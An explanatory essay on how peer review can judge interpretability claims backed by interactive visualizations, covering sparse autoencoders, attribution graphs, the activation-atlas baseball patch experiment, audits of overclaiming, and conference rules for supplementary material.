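# How peer review can evaluate interpretability claims made through interactive visualizations

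## What reviewers are shown when the evidence is an interactive display

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field of AI, try to explain how a neural network arrives at its output by examining the numbers inside it. They often publish their evidence as an interactive display, a web page or program in which the reader browses examples and follows links instead of reading a fixed figure. Peer review, in which a conference or journal asks other researchers to judge a paper before accepting it, developed around documents that one person can read from start to finish. A display may hold millions of items, so reviewers have to decide how much a paper can claim without opening most of its evidence.

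### Features, circuits, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies numbers from the previous layer by weights set during training, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 numbers for each input, which can be pictured as a point in 512-dimensional space. A language model does this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Finally, it gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next.

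A *feature* is a neuron, or a direction in the space of neuron activations, that researchers say responds to one describable property of the input. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of curve detectors in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. These neurons respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. The paper's case for them is unusually thorough. It makes seven separate arguments, which include drawing artificial curves to see whether the neurons respond and setting weights by hand to rebuild the detector. Other neurons don't respond to a single describable property. One in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they are a large part of why the field moved from studying single neurons to studying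 directions.

A *circuit* is a set of connected components inside a model that researchers say carries out one task. In InceptionV1, for example, a feature for cars takes input from earlier features for wheels and windows. These features and the weights that connect them form a small circuit.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied one to a language model with a single layer of 512 such neurons and got 4,096 features out. The autoencoder approximates the layer's activations **x** as

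**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

where **b** is a constant, each **d**ᵢ is the direction of one feature, and fᵢ(**x**) is how active that feature is on this input. Training penalises two things, the error of the approximation and the total size of the fᵢ, and the second penalty pushes most of them to zero. One of the resulting features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active. No single neuron does the same job; the closest match responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

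An *intervention* changes or removes part of a model's internal activity to see how its output changes. When Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's answers began to bring up the bridge whatever the question. Interventions matter because a sparse autoencoder learns only from activations, and could in principle pick up a pattern in the text that the model never uses. Bricken and colleagues tested for this by setting the Arabic feature to zero. The model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, which is decent evidence that the model uses the feature.

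*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this sort of research into decomposing a network, describing the parts and validating the descriptions. A sparse autoencoder decomposes the network, a person describes the parts by reading examples, and an intervention helps validate the descriptions. Most of what a reader browses in a display is part of the description step.

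This vocabulary is not fully settled. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reserves the word "feature" for something whose activity both predicts a concept and helps cause the model's behaviour. By that definition, a page of matching examples is not enough to establish a feature, though authors often use the word once they have such a page. It is also unclear whether sparse autoencoders find better units than the model's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features.

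### What the reader sees and what came before it

The activation map, which shows internal activity as a picture, is the oldest of the displays still in use. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) contains an early set for GoogLeNet, an image classifier. The reader sees a photograph of a labrador under a grid, with each cell holding a small synthetic image of what the network detects there, such as a floppy ear. Hovering over a cell shows which classes that part of the photograph supports. To make the display, the researchers first ran the photograph through the network, then generated each small image by adjusting pixels until they strongly activated the relevant neurons, and finally estimated each part's effect on the classification. The activation atlas applies the same idea to a large number of photographs. For language models, Bricken and colleagues drew a map on which every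 dot is a feature. They used UMAP, an algorithm that flattens a many-dimensional space into a plane and is designed to keep neighbours together. Flattening distorts distances, so two dots that are side by side on the screen may not be close in the model.

A *feature dashboard* is a page that shows one feature's strongest examples, its activation levels and often a short label. The main public collection is Neuronpedia, an open-source site that holds more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data, and lets users search over 50 million features and other directions. Its dashboards list the passages that activate a feature most, the tokens whose logits the feature raises or lowers most, and the share of all tokens on which it is active. Visitors can also enter new text to see whether the feature activates, or press a button to jump to a random entry.

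One interactive page on Neuronpedia describes a feature that promotes the word "dashboard" in capitalised, plural and truncated forms. The feature is one of 131,072 from a single sparse autoencoder. To build the page, somebody ran the model over 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens, and recorded where the feature was active. The page lists the feature as active on 0.003% of tokens. If that figure was measured on the same passages, all the page's evidence about when the feature fires comes from roughly ninety tokens.

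Labels deserve particular care because a program often writes them. One recipe, Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, gives a language model 24 tokens of text around each of the strongest activations, along with the ten tokens the feature promotes most, but no weak activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes on the research behind the Golden Gate Bridge feature, objects to naming features this way because the text has nothing to do with the bridge most of the time that the feature is active. Bricken and colleagues measured the Arabic feature across its whole range and found that 98% of the tokens are Arabic where its activation is above 5, but only 25% are where it is barely active.

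An *attribution graph* shows the steps that lead from one prompt to one answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The simplified graph shows the words of the prompt at the bottom and the answer at the top, connected by arrows through boxes with names such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The graph suggests that the model first works out the state and then its capital, although it also shows a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. The reader can open the feature dashboards behind each box.

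A good deal of computation, and some human judgement, lies between the model and that picture. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the procedure:

1. They train a replacement for the model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that contain its neurons. The replacement uses sparse features instead, up to 30 million of them for Claude 3.5 Haiku.
2. Since the replacement is imperfect, they add "error nodes" for each prompt, which make up the difference between replacement and original. They also hold fixed the model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between tokens.
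3. They compute an arrow from each active feature to each later one. Its strength is the activation of the first feature multiplied by the weight that connects the two.
4. They prune. The default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and give up about 20% of the behaviour that the full graph explains.
5. A person reads the dashboards of the remaining features, names them, and groups those that seem to play the same role into one box.

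The second step makes the patched replacement's output match the original's exactly on that prompt, but it does not ensure that both compute it the same way. Without the patch, the best replacement for an 18-layer test model agreed with the original's top prediction on half of a set of prompts that left out the easiest ones. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervention. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", a strong result that is much harder to explain away than the graph alone.

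Readers are most likely to overlook the fifth step. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping and found no method that met their needs. *ADAG* (2026), which returns to the Dallas example, notes that the earlier findings came from people interpreting graphs by hand, and offers a pipeline that forms and describes the groups automatically. Making new graphs has become easy. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that produces them for popular open-weight models, and Neuronpedia provides the interface. By late 2026, Neuronpedia also had a browser for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and a tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences.

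### Why researchers publish displays

An obvious reason to use an interactive display is the quantity of evidence. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* observed that, in models with tens of thousands of neurons, showing every neuron overwhelms the reader and any grouping leaves out information. With 30 million features, there are roughly a thousand times as many items to show. Even a pruned attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, too many to print legibly on a page.

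Good quantitative measures are also scarce. Bricken and colleagues spent some time looking for a single measure of whether their autoencoder was working and found nothing satisfactory. One information-theoretic candidate did not track how interpretable the features looked to a person. They relied instead on several signals, and the first on their list was whether the features made sense when inspected.

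Even when a number is available, it can leave out the interesting details. The activity of the Arabic feature has a respectable correlation of 0.74 with a computed score for Arabic script, but the correlation doesn't show where the two differ. Readers can find some of these differences by browsing. For example, the feature stays inactive on the Arabic prefix for "the", and a second Arabic feature becomes active in exactly those places. Knowing this helps a reader understand the model better than the correlation alone would.

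Lindsey and colleagues hold that qualitative investigations are ultimately the best way to judge a method's value, much as a microscope is judged by the discoveries it leads to. This seems right about how a young field learns, but it is less convincing as a standard of proof, since the people who judge whether the features make sense are usually the people who built the method. Unlike a static figure, a public display lets outsiders examine the same material and disagree, but it serves as a check only if someone actually examines it.

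### How an ordinary paper passes through review

Most machine-learning research first appears at annual conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Authors upload a PDF by a fixed deadline, typically with eight to ten pages of main text followed by references and an appendix of any length. They can usually attach code or other supplementary material, which reviewers are free to ignore. The programme chairs assign each paper to an area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of submissions. Three or more reviewers then read it. Reviewers are unpaid, many are doctoral students, and many have papers under review at the same conference. Each has a few weeks to review several papers.

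Review at these conferences is double-blind, so reviewers and authors do not know each other's identities. Each reviewer writes a report with a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions and scores. The authors reply, then the reviewers discuss the paper with the area chair and may change their scores. The area chair recommends acceptance or rejection, and the programme chairs make the final decision. Because the conference date is fixed, authors rarely have time to run a large new set of experiments.

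Journals have no shared submission deadline. An editor reads each submission first and may reject it immediately. Otherwise the editor sends it to two or three reviewers. In many journals the reviewers know the authors' names but stay anonymous themselves, though *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is double-blind. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for revisions, and a revised version often goes back to the same reviewers. This process suits interactive displays rather better, because a reviewer can ask for a missing analysis and then check the revision for it.

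In both systems, the decision is whether to publish the paper. Reviewers seldom rerun experiments, and acceptance does not certify each claim separately. Some of the best-known work of this kind has never been peer reviewed, including *Circuit Tracing* and its companion, which Anthropic published on its own site. Barez and colleagues colour-code the research in their overview by whether it had been formally published.

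### A few views in the PDF, a claim about the whole display

Reviewers therefore receive a document with room for only a handful of views. Bricken and colleagues examine features for four contexts in detail: Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits). They state that they cherry-picked these features to be easier to analyse. They also argue that the typical feature among all 4,096 is interpretable, and they rightly support this claim with a separate analysis, since the four detailed cases cannot support it. If only one feature in a hundred were interpretable, there would still be about forty to choose from, and the four in the PDF could look exactly the same.

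Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are successes. They describe these cases as existence proofs, evidence that a particular mechanism operates in a particular context. A chosen example with a good intervention may be enough to support a claim this narrow. The problem arises when a paper uses the same kind of example to draw conclusions about how the model reasons in general or what its features are like.

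The problem remains even when the whole display is online. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their interface takes some time to master. A reviewer who spent one minute on each of the 131,072 features in the autoencoder behind the "dashboard" page would need nearly 2,200 hours, more than a working year.

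## Listing a paper's claims and the evidence each one needs

Since nobody can open everything, it makes sense for a reviewer to start by working out what the paper asks readers to believe. A single labelled dashboard can carry several claims, and they don't all need the same evidence. Take the Arabic feature again. A paper that presents it under the name "Arabic script" might be making any of these claims:

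1. **The pattern is there.** The passages on the page are mostly in Arabic script.
2. **It is typical.** Most other features in the display are about as easy to describe.
3. **The label is right.** "Arabic script" describes what the feature responds to in general, including text that the page doesn't show.
4. **The model uses it.** The feature's activity helps to cause the model's predictions.
5. **It holds in other models.** A model with different starting weights, or a different size or design, has a similar feature.

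Reviewers can largely confirm that a pattern exists by browsing the visualization, but browsing provides much less evidence for the other four kinds of claim. Reviewers can copy each claim from the abstract, captions and conclusion into a list, then note its kind and the experiment that supports it. Labels inside the display belong on the list too. Naming a box "say a capital" in an attribution graph amounts to claiming that the label is right and that the model uses the feature, even if the paper's text is more careful.

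### How far looking goes

Even seeing a pattern is less reliable than it feels. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied an early language model from Google. Two annotators judged whether sets of ten sentences had something in common, without knowing whether a set held a neuron's strongest examples or a random draw. Both saw a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. The difference is large, so most of the patterns were real. However, in another 11 random sets, one annotator saw a pattern and the other didn't. On average, then, a single annotator saw a pattern in about a third of the random sets, and a reviewer browsing alone could make the same mistake. A simple remedy is to have two people judge the examples blind, with random sets mixed in. It also helps to compare neurons with a null baseline of random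 directions in the model's activity, which produced patterns about as often as neurons did.

To show that a pattern is typical, authors need to examine a random sample instead of showcase examples and count the failures. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, inspected a random sample of 128 neurons in an image classifier. They judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated ones. With a sample of that size, these percentages are uncertain by about eight points either way. The researchers still had to decide what counted as meaningful, but readers can see how many neurons failed.

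A label can fit a neuron's top examples in one collection of text but not in another, and a dashboard built from a single collection can't show this. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied a neuron whose most activating sentences in a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia, its top sentences began with the dates of events, such as the Battle of Britain. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking something out of a coat or pocket, such as a walkie-talkie or a business card. Across four collections, the annotated neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each, so a label needs testing on data other than the data that suggested it.

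*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) offers another reason for such illusions. Someone who reads only the examples that activate a neuron most strongly checks whether those examples fit the label, but not whether other text that fits the label activates the neuron. A label as vague as "text" would pass that check perfectly. The F1 score, a standard measure that combines both checks, passed the paper's sanity tests, while a correlation computed on top and random examples failed one of them. The Arabic feature does not activate on the prefix for "the", and someone would find that kind of gap only by starting from Arabic text and looking for places where the feature is inactive.

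The claim that the model uses a feature needs evidence from an intervention, because a feature's associations can differ from its effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) also takes the position that an intervention is needed. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested the 150 features most strongly associated with concepts in each model and layer it studied, to see whether changing a feature affected predictions of its concept more than other predictions. Strong association predicted this only imperfectly.

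*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes one such failure. A feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because its top examples showed a chatbot denying that it had thoughts or emotions. If the label also described the feature's effect, turning the feature down should have steadily suppressed disclaimers without changing other answers. Tests at five strengths on eight prompts about the model's identity contradicted this. At one high setting, only 12 of 96 answers kept a normal variety of words without repeating phrases, compared with 89 of 96 when the feature was not changed. An automatic detector for broken text flagged none of the answers at that setting. Reviewers should therefore ask to see some of the outputs an intervention produces, as well as the summary of its effect.

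Interventions can make part of a model look more or less important than it is. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that changing activity along an arbitrary direction can have the expected effect even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction, because the change may act through a usually dormant pathway. They also cite earlier research in which later components took over the job of a removed component, making it look unimportant. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a feature, unless the same test can detect an effect that is known to exist. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* includes positive controls for this reason, using directions calculated to change the prediction of the concept's token.

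The claim that a finding holds in other models is often vague about what should carry over. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which components of two models might correspond:

- they perform the same function;
- they sit at a similar depth;
- they appear at a similar point in training;
- they connect to other components in the same way;
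- they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

These can give different answers for the same component. Trott studied attention heads that focus on the previous token, in nine training runs at each of four model sizes. The heads emerged at about the same time in every run, after about two billion tokens of text, but their positions varied considerably more than their timing. A reviewer who reads that a circuit "exists in other models" should ask which of these correspondences the authors checked, and in how many models. Sharkey and colleagues note that the vast majority of the field's research has covered three model families, so it is still unclear whether findings carry over to others.

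Results that look equally convincing in one model may not all hold in others. In the classifier that Mu and Andreas studied, one neuron that supported the answer "swimming hole" responded to water that wasn't blue. Colouring the water in a photograph blue changed the answer to "grotto", both in that classifier and in many of the other networks they tried. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the answer to "clean room", but this effect didn't appear across the other networks. A reader couldn't have predicted from the original examples which result would transfer.

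### The baseball and the whale

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) is a good paper to practise on. It appeared in *Distill*, a peer-reviewed online journal that published interactive articles, and it maps InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors. The researchers ran a million photographs through the network and recorded its activity at one random position in each. They used UMAP to project these records onto a plane, laid a grid over it, averaged the activity within each cell and generated a small synthetic image for each average. The resulting atlas has regions that resemble animal heads, water, plants or food. Each cell is also labelled with the class that its activity most supports, according to a linear approximation.

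A variant of the atlas compares two classes by placing activity on the side of the class it supports more. On the shark side of the map for "grey whale" and "great white shark", the researchers noticed an icon that looked like the red stitching on a baseball, and the class it supported most was "baseball". They suspected that a single detector was responding both to stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, pasting a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale should make the network classify the image as "great white shark". It did, and enlarging the baseball changed the classification to "baseball".

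This is much better evidence than the map alone, because the prediction was odd and specific, and the network could easily have given some other answer. Carter and colleagues then tested ten such patches on 1,000 training photographs per class. About 2 in 5 answers flipped to the predicted class, rising to about 1 in 2 when they allowed the best of the four corners and the most effective patch size.

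Success rates vary widely between patches, which the average doesn't show. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, by two of the article's authors, reports that noodles pasted onto a photograph of a frying pan fooled the model 45% of the time, while some other patches worked up to 93% of the time. If a few patches work that often and the average is 40 or 50%, others must work much less often. A reviewer should ask for each patch's result.

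A pasted patch also hides part of the whale, which might be enough to change the network's answer. To check this, Carter and colleagues compared each patch with one made of random noise. If noise of the same size in the same place rarely produces "great white shark", then hiding part of the whale doesn't explain the change. This control is sensible but narrow. Noise doesn't resemble any object, so the comparison doesn't show whether an orange or a tennis ball would work as well as a baseball, which matters if the claim is about stitching.

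It also matters how often the network calls an unaltered whale a shark, since both are large sea animals and some photographs may already be close calls. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, subtract the share of unpatched photographs that the network already assigns to the target class. As a further control, they use patches cut from the centre of real photographs of the target class. In a test on pairs of easily confused classes, 10.4% of these control patches worked at least half the time, compared with 6.9% of the patches that their search had found. Since even patches from real photographs of the target class usually fail, this control gives a sense of what counts as a high success rate, which a control made of noise can't.

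The 2 in 5 figure estimates how often a patch works without choosing the best corner and size. If the researchers made that choice separately for each photograph, the 1 in 2 figure estimates how often at least one of several attempts works, and more attempts can only raise it. The rise is fairly small. If each of the four corners had an independent 40% chance of success, at least one would succeed on 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%, of the photographs. A rise to only 50% suggests that the patch works almost anywhere on some photographs and nowhere on others.

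If the researchers instead picked one best placement for all the photographs, they tuned the attack on the same pictures they used to score it. Authors can avoid this by choosing the placement on half of the photographs and reporting the result on the other half. In either case, a fair comparison gives the noise patch the same choice of corners and sizes. Casper and colleagues avoided the issue by putting their patches in random positions. For the atlas article, a reviewer should treat 2 in 5 as the main result.

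Several claims remain untested. The article's patches come from only three of the 499,500 possible pairs among a thousand classes: snorkel and scuba diver, grey whale and great white shark, and frying pan and wok. Carter and colleagues say that some comparisons reveal no such patches, that some icons have no effect, and that they cherry-picked certain views for brevity. The 2 in 5 figure is therefore the success rate of selected patches, and a reviewer can't use it to judge how often reading an atlas leads to a correct prediction. To measure that, someone would have to draw pairs of classes at random, write down a prediction for each before testing it, and count the failures.

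The label is also uncertain. Carter and colleagues attribute the baseball effect to one detector with two roles, but they suspect that noodles work because they appeared in more training photographs of woks than of frying pans. The patch test was positive in both cases, so a reviewer can't use it to determine which explanation is correct. For the baseball, Carter and colleagues could have compared ordinary baseballs with ones with the stitching edited out, and checked whether photographs of sharks' mouths produce the same internal activity.

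The claim that the model uses the detector on the map needs separate evidence, because the patch changes the photograph and its effect could pass through any part of the network. The direct test would be to remove the suspected direction from the network's activity and see whether the baseball still makes the model label whales as sharks.

Carter and colleagues tested the patches on only one model. Casper and colleagues later looked for similar weaknesses in ResNet-18, a different network trained on photographs from the same collection. Their automated search reproduced all nine successful attacks of this kind that they knew of, including the three from the atlas article, and in most cases it found objects similar to the original ones. This is decent evidence that the weakness isn't unique to InceptionV1, but weaker evidence that ResNet-18 contains the same detector, because the two networks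 could have learned the same association from the photographs and implemented it differently. The search kept only the best 10 of 300 candidate patches for each attack, so its success rates describe selected patches too.

The article also describes limits of the map itself. An atlas shows only the activity that its sample of photographs produces. The layout can be very sensitive to the settings of the flattening algorithm, and a badly chosen grid can average away important features. Paths that look smooth on the map, such as one that seems to run from a single person to a crowd, may not be smooth in the original space. The authors also say that atlases of two slightly different models are hard to compare, so two maps side by side would be weak evidence that a finding holds in both models. A reviewer can reasonably ask for the same map under a few different settings, to see whether the icon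 that led to the prediction still appears.

### Two audits of wording against method

The caveats in the atlas article are easy to find. Two 2026 audits tried to measure how often interpretability papers state their claims more strongly than their methods support.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) compares claims with methods using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, where two things occur together. The middle rung is intervention, where changing one thing changes the other. The top rung is the counterfactual, where the output for a particular input would have been different if the activity had been different. The paper places phrases such as "activates on" on the lowest rung, "mediates" on the middle one, and "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" at the top. Collecting the examples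 that activate a feature most strongly shows only association, so a paper that relies on them to say the feature "represents honesty" is making a claim two rungs above its evidence.

They coded 186 claims in 50 papers. Of the 185 that they could score, 53.5% went further than their method supported, 41.1% by one rung and 12.4% by two. When they excused 12 claims that had failed only because of a conventional verb or the word "the", the share fell to 47%.

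According to the appendix, Claude Opus 4.5 read the papers, extracted the claims and assigned the rungs, with human oversight. People defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples and arranged a check of 43 claims in 12 papers against the originals. The check led to corrections for 16% of those claims. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then classified all the claims independently. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.66 for the method's rung but 0.56 for the claim's rung, below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance.

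The result depends heavily on which model does the coding. The share of claims that went beyond what their method could support ranged from 34% with DeepSeek V3 to 66% with Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 itself produced 42% when given a fixed prompt. The coding rules are also debatable. They treat "may encode" the same as "encodes", so an author gets no credit for hedging. They also place "encodes" on the top rung, but a checklist for authors in the same appendix uses "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. It seems harsh to count the verb against other authors when the researchers classify it inconsistently themselves.

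Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their percentage as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. One of their worked examples of overstated language comes from a paper whose results several groups have replicated. The checklist is probably more useful to a reviewer than the percentage. Authors complete it by stating what they measured, which rung their evidence and their claim are on, which alternatives they haven't ruled out, what they varied, and where the claim stops applying.

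Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, discuss another omission, the failure to state identification assumptions. These are the conditions that must hold for an experiment to establish the cause it is meant to establish. In activation patching, for example, researchers copy some internal activity from one run of a model into another. If the output changes, they can conclude that the copied component normally carries the behaviour only by assuming that the copying didn't set off some other pathway. A larger change doesn't make that assumption any safer. Similarly, turning up a sparse autoencoder's feature can show that it affects behaviour, but not that it is one of the model's basic units. Lin and Liu cite research in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained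 on the same data.

One coder first examined ten papers that Lin and Liu had deliberately selected. None had a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five papers used a validation measure to support a causal claim without separating it from the assumptions, and three more partly did so. Two coders then independently judged 30 papers. The table shows how often they agreed and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

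| What the coders judged | Same answer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim the abstract makes | 80% | 0.56 |
| Whether the paper discloses its assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Whether it includes a test that could prove it wrong | 77% | 0.52 |
| Whether a validation measure stands in for the assumptions | 77% | 0.43 |

The coders saw only each paper's abstract, title, research strand, venue and year. The audit's main result was that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section on assumptions, but this is very weak evidence because an abstract wouldn't show such a section. The number of papers that substituted a validation measure for assumptions was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. They argue that the low agreement on disclosure supports their case, since clear statements would have been easy to recognise, but vague coding rules or the reliance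 on abstracts could explain it equally well. Lin and Liu also describe the research behind the Arabic feature as a study of GPT-2, when its model was a one-layer network trained for the purpose, a small error that somewhat lowers confidence in their audit.

### A rule for disclosing assumptions

The rule that Lin and Liu propose doesn't depend on their counts. It borrows a habit from econometrics, where authors who claim a causal effect are expected to say what would have to be true for their evidence to establish it. They want conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists:

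1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or a claim about association.
2. If the abstract makes a causal claim, name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section of the main text, and explain why each is plausible and what evidence supports it.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test that could refute it, an analysis of how the results would change if it were false, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
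5. Discuss how the paper's conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

In the baseball example, the rule would require the authors to say whether they are claiming that the stitching detector causes the shark answers. If they are, the patch test is their strategy, and one assumption is that the baseball raises the score for "shark" only through that detector. Stating that assumption would make it hard to overlook that no experiment tests it. They could instead claim only that baseball patches change the network's answers, which their test supports well.

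Authors may fill the new section with boilerplate. Lin and Liu accept this risk but say that guidance for reviewers should distinguish substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones. Reviewers, who are already short of time, would then have to do the sorting, and an author could still list "we assume that our features are meaningful" without learning or revealing anything. The fourth requirement is the best protection, because a convincing boilerplate test is harder to write than a boilerplate assumption. But authors can meet its weakest option with one sentence about what would count against the claim, and those in a hurry will presumably do so. A reviewer can then ask for an actual test of the assumption that matters most to the paper's main claim.

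## Getting the display, data and code to reviewers

What authors share determines how many of the claims on that list a reviewer can check. A reviewer with only six screenshots of the Arabic feature can't find the Arabic words on which it stays inactive. There are roughly five levels of access, and each usually builds on the ones before it.

| Access | What a reviewer can now check | What is still out of reach |
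|---|---|---|
| Screenshots or video | The pattern is there, for the items shown | Any item the authors didn't choose |
| Frozen copy of the display | The pattern is there, for any item; it is typical, if the display holds every item or a random sample | Text on which a feature is inactive |
| Full data | The label is right, on the text the authors used | New text and new interventions |
| Code | How the authors produced their evidence for any of the five claims | New results, unless the model is available too |
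| Model weights | The label is right on new text; the model uses the feature; the finding holds in other models, if their weights are available | Whatever the reviewer has no time or computing power to run |

A video shows that the display works, but reviewers see only what the authors chose to show. A frozen copy, which nobody can alter after submission, lets reviewers explore the display themselves. They can open items at random and count how many look like the showcase examples. They can only partly test a feature's label, because a dashboard mostly contains text on which the feature was active.

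"Full data" should mean the activations on all the text, including the zeros. Authors sometimes use the phrase for a file with the twenty strongest examples of each feature, which is the display in another format. For an intervention, the full data are all the outputs. In the "AI self-disclaimer" case, a few minutes reading all the answers in a text file could have shown a reviewer the broken text that the automatic detector missed.

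Code is useful even to a reviewer who never runs it, because it records choices that authors forget to mention, such as a filter that drops rare features before they reach the display. In the baseball experiment, the code that places the patch would show how the researchers picked the best corner.

A reviewer needs the model's weights to run a new intervention, such as the direct test of the stitching detector that the baseball experiment lacks. Few reviewers will do this during a normal review period, and nobody should expect them to. But if a paper's main claim is that the model uses a feature, and the authors supply only a display, the reviewer has to take the intervention results on trust. Reviewers in other sciences do this all the time, and it isn't a reason to reject a paper, but it is worth mentioning in the review.

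### Rules at the large conferences

The large machine-learning conferences let authors submit much more than a PDF, but they don't require reviewers to open the extra material. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that they are welcome to read supplementary material but don't have to. ICLR, in its 2027 rules, encourages them to look at it without requiring it, and ICML leaves the decision to them. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has the same policy for ordinary submissions. The rules differ more on links and on what authors can add later.

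| Venue | Links in the submission | Separate uploads | After the reviews appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Allowed if reviewers can browse anonymously | One ZIP file of up to 100 MB | Text responses only; no new files or revisions |
| ICLR 2027 | Demonstrations allowed if anonymous and the host doesn't track visitors | Code and other material | Authors can revise the paper and supplement for two weeks |
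| ICML 2026 | Anonymous repositories for code and data | Code, data and related manuscripts | Text responses; no revised paper |
| TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* and author guidelines | All material must be anonymous | Up to 100 MB | Repeated revisions during a discussion of two to four weeks |

ICML tells authors to put anything critical to the evaluation in the main body, which can be eight pages long. For a paper built around a display, that means the PDF needs the sampling procedure, the number of failures and the intervention results, which the display can then support. If the main evidence is only on a website, reviewers are free to skip it.

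The rules in the last column affect what a reviewer can usefully ask for. Suppose a NeurIPS reviewer wants to see twenty features drawn at random. The authors can't upload a new display or link to one, and their response to each review can have at most 10,000 characters. If a 24-token excerpt takes about 100 characters, they can fit five excerpts per feature and nothing else. Those excerpts are a tolerable way to check whether patterns exist, but they leave out the activation levels and all the surrounding context. At ICLR, the authors could add the twenty dashboards to the supplement.

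NeurIPS makes a partial exception for code, which authors can send to the area chair as an anonymous link if a reviewer asks for it. ICLR authors can upload code with the paper, link to an anonymous repository, or wait until discussion opens and post a link that only the reviewers and area chairs can see. The first two methods eventually make the code public, so the third may suit authors who would otherwise share nothing. Reviewers at both conferences can therefore realistically ask for code, provided they do so in their first report.

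### Venues built for interactive work

TMLR has tried to put the paper and its display in one document. According to TMLR (2026), the journal announced a format called Beyond PDF on 25 November 2025. Authors submit an HTML article that can contain interactive figures and videos. They upload it as a zipped folder instead of hosting it themselves, so the review can stay double-blind. TMLR was already considering interactive submissions when it opened in 2022, and it was still testing an internal version when it wrote its annual report for 2024.

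The main advantage of putting the display in the middle of the article is that reviewers can't easily ignore it, which they are allowed to do with a supplement. They can still look only at its opening view and scroll on. The format doesn't by itself supply the data behind the figure or the means to run the model, so it moves a paper from the first level of access to the second.

It is unclear how many papers have used the format. TMLR's *Accepted papers* marks categories such as surveys, reproductions and award winners, but has no certification for Beyond PDF articles. The journal's general author guidelines, which carry a 2024 copyright date, still require a PDF made with its LaTeX template, which probably discourages authors from using the format.

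ICLR's blog post track, which also publishes web articles, hosts submissions differently. According to ICLR's *A more open process*, authors submit an anonymised post to the track's own repository, and an automated program builds the page and puts it at a public address. Reviewers read it there and post their reviews on OpenReview, the site that many of these venues use. The conference asks them not to look at the repository's history, which may reveal who wrote the post. The organisers therefore accept somewhat weaker anonymity so that reviewers can open the page in a browser without any setup.

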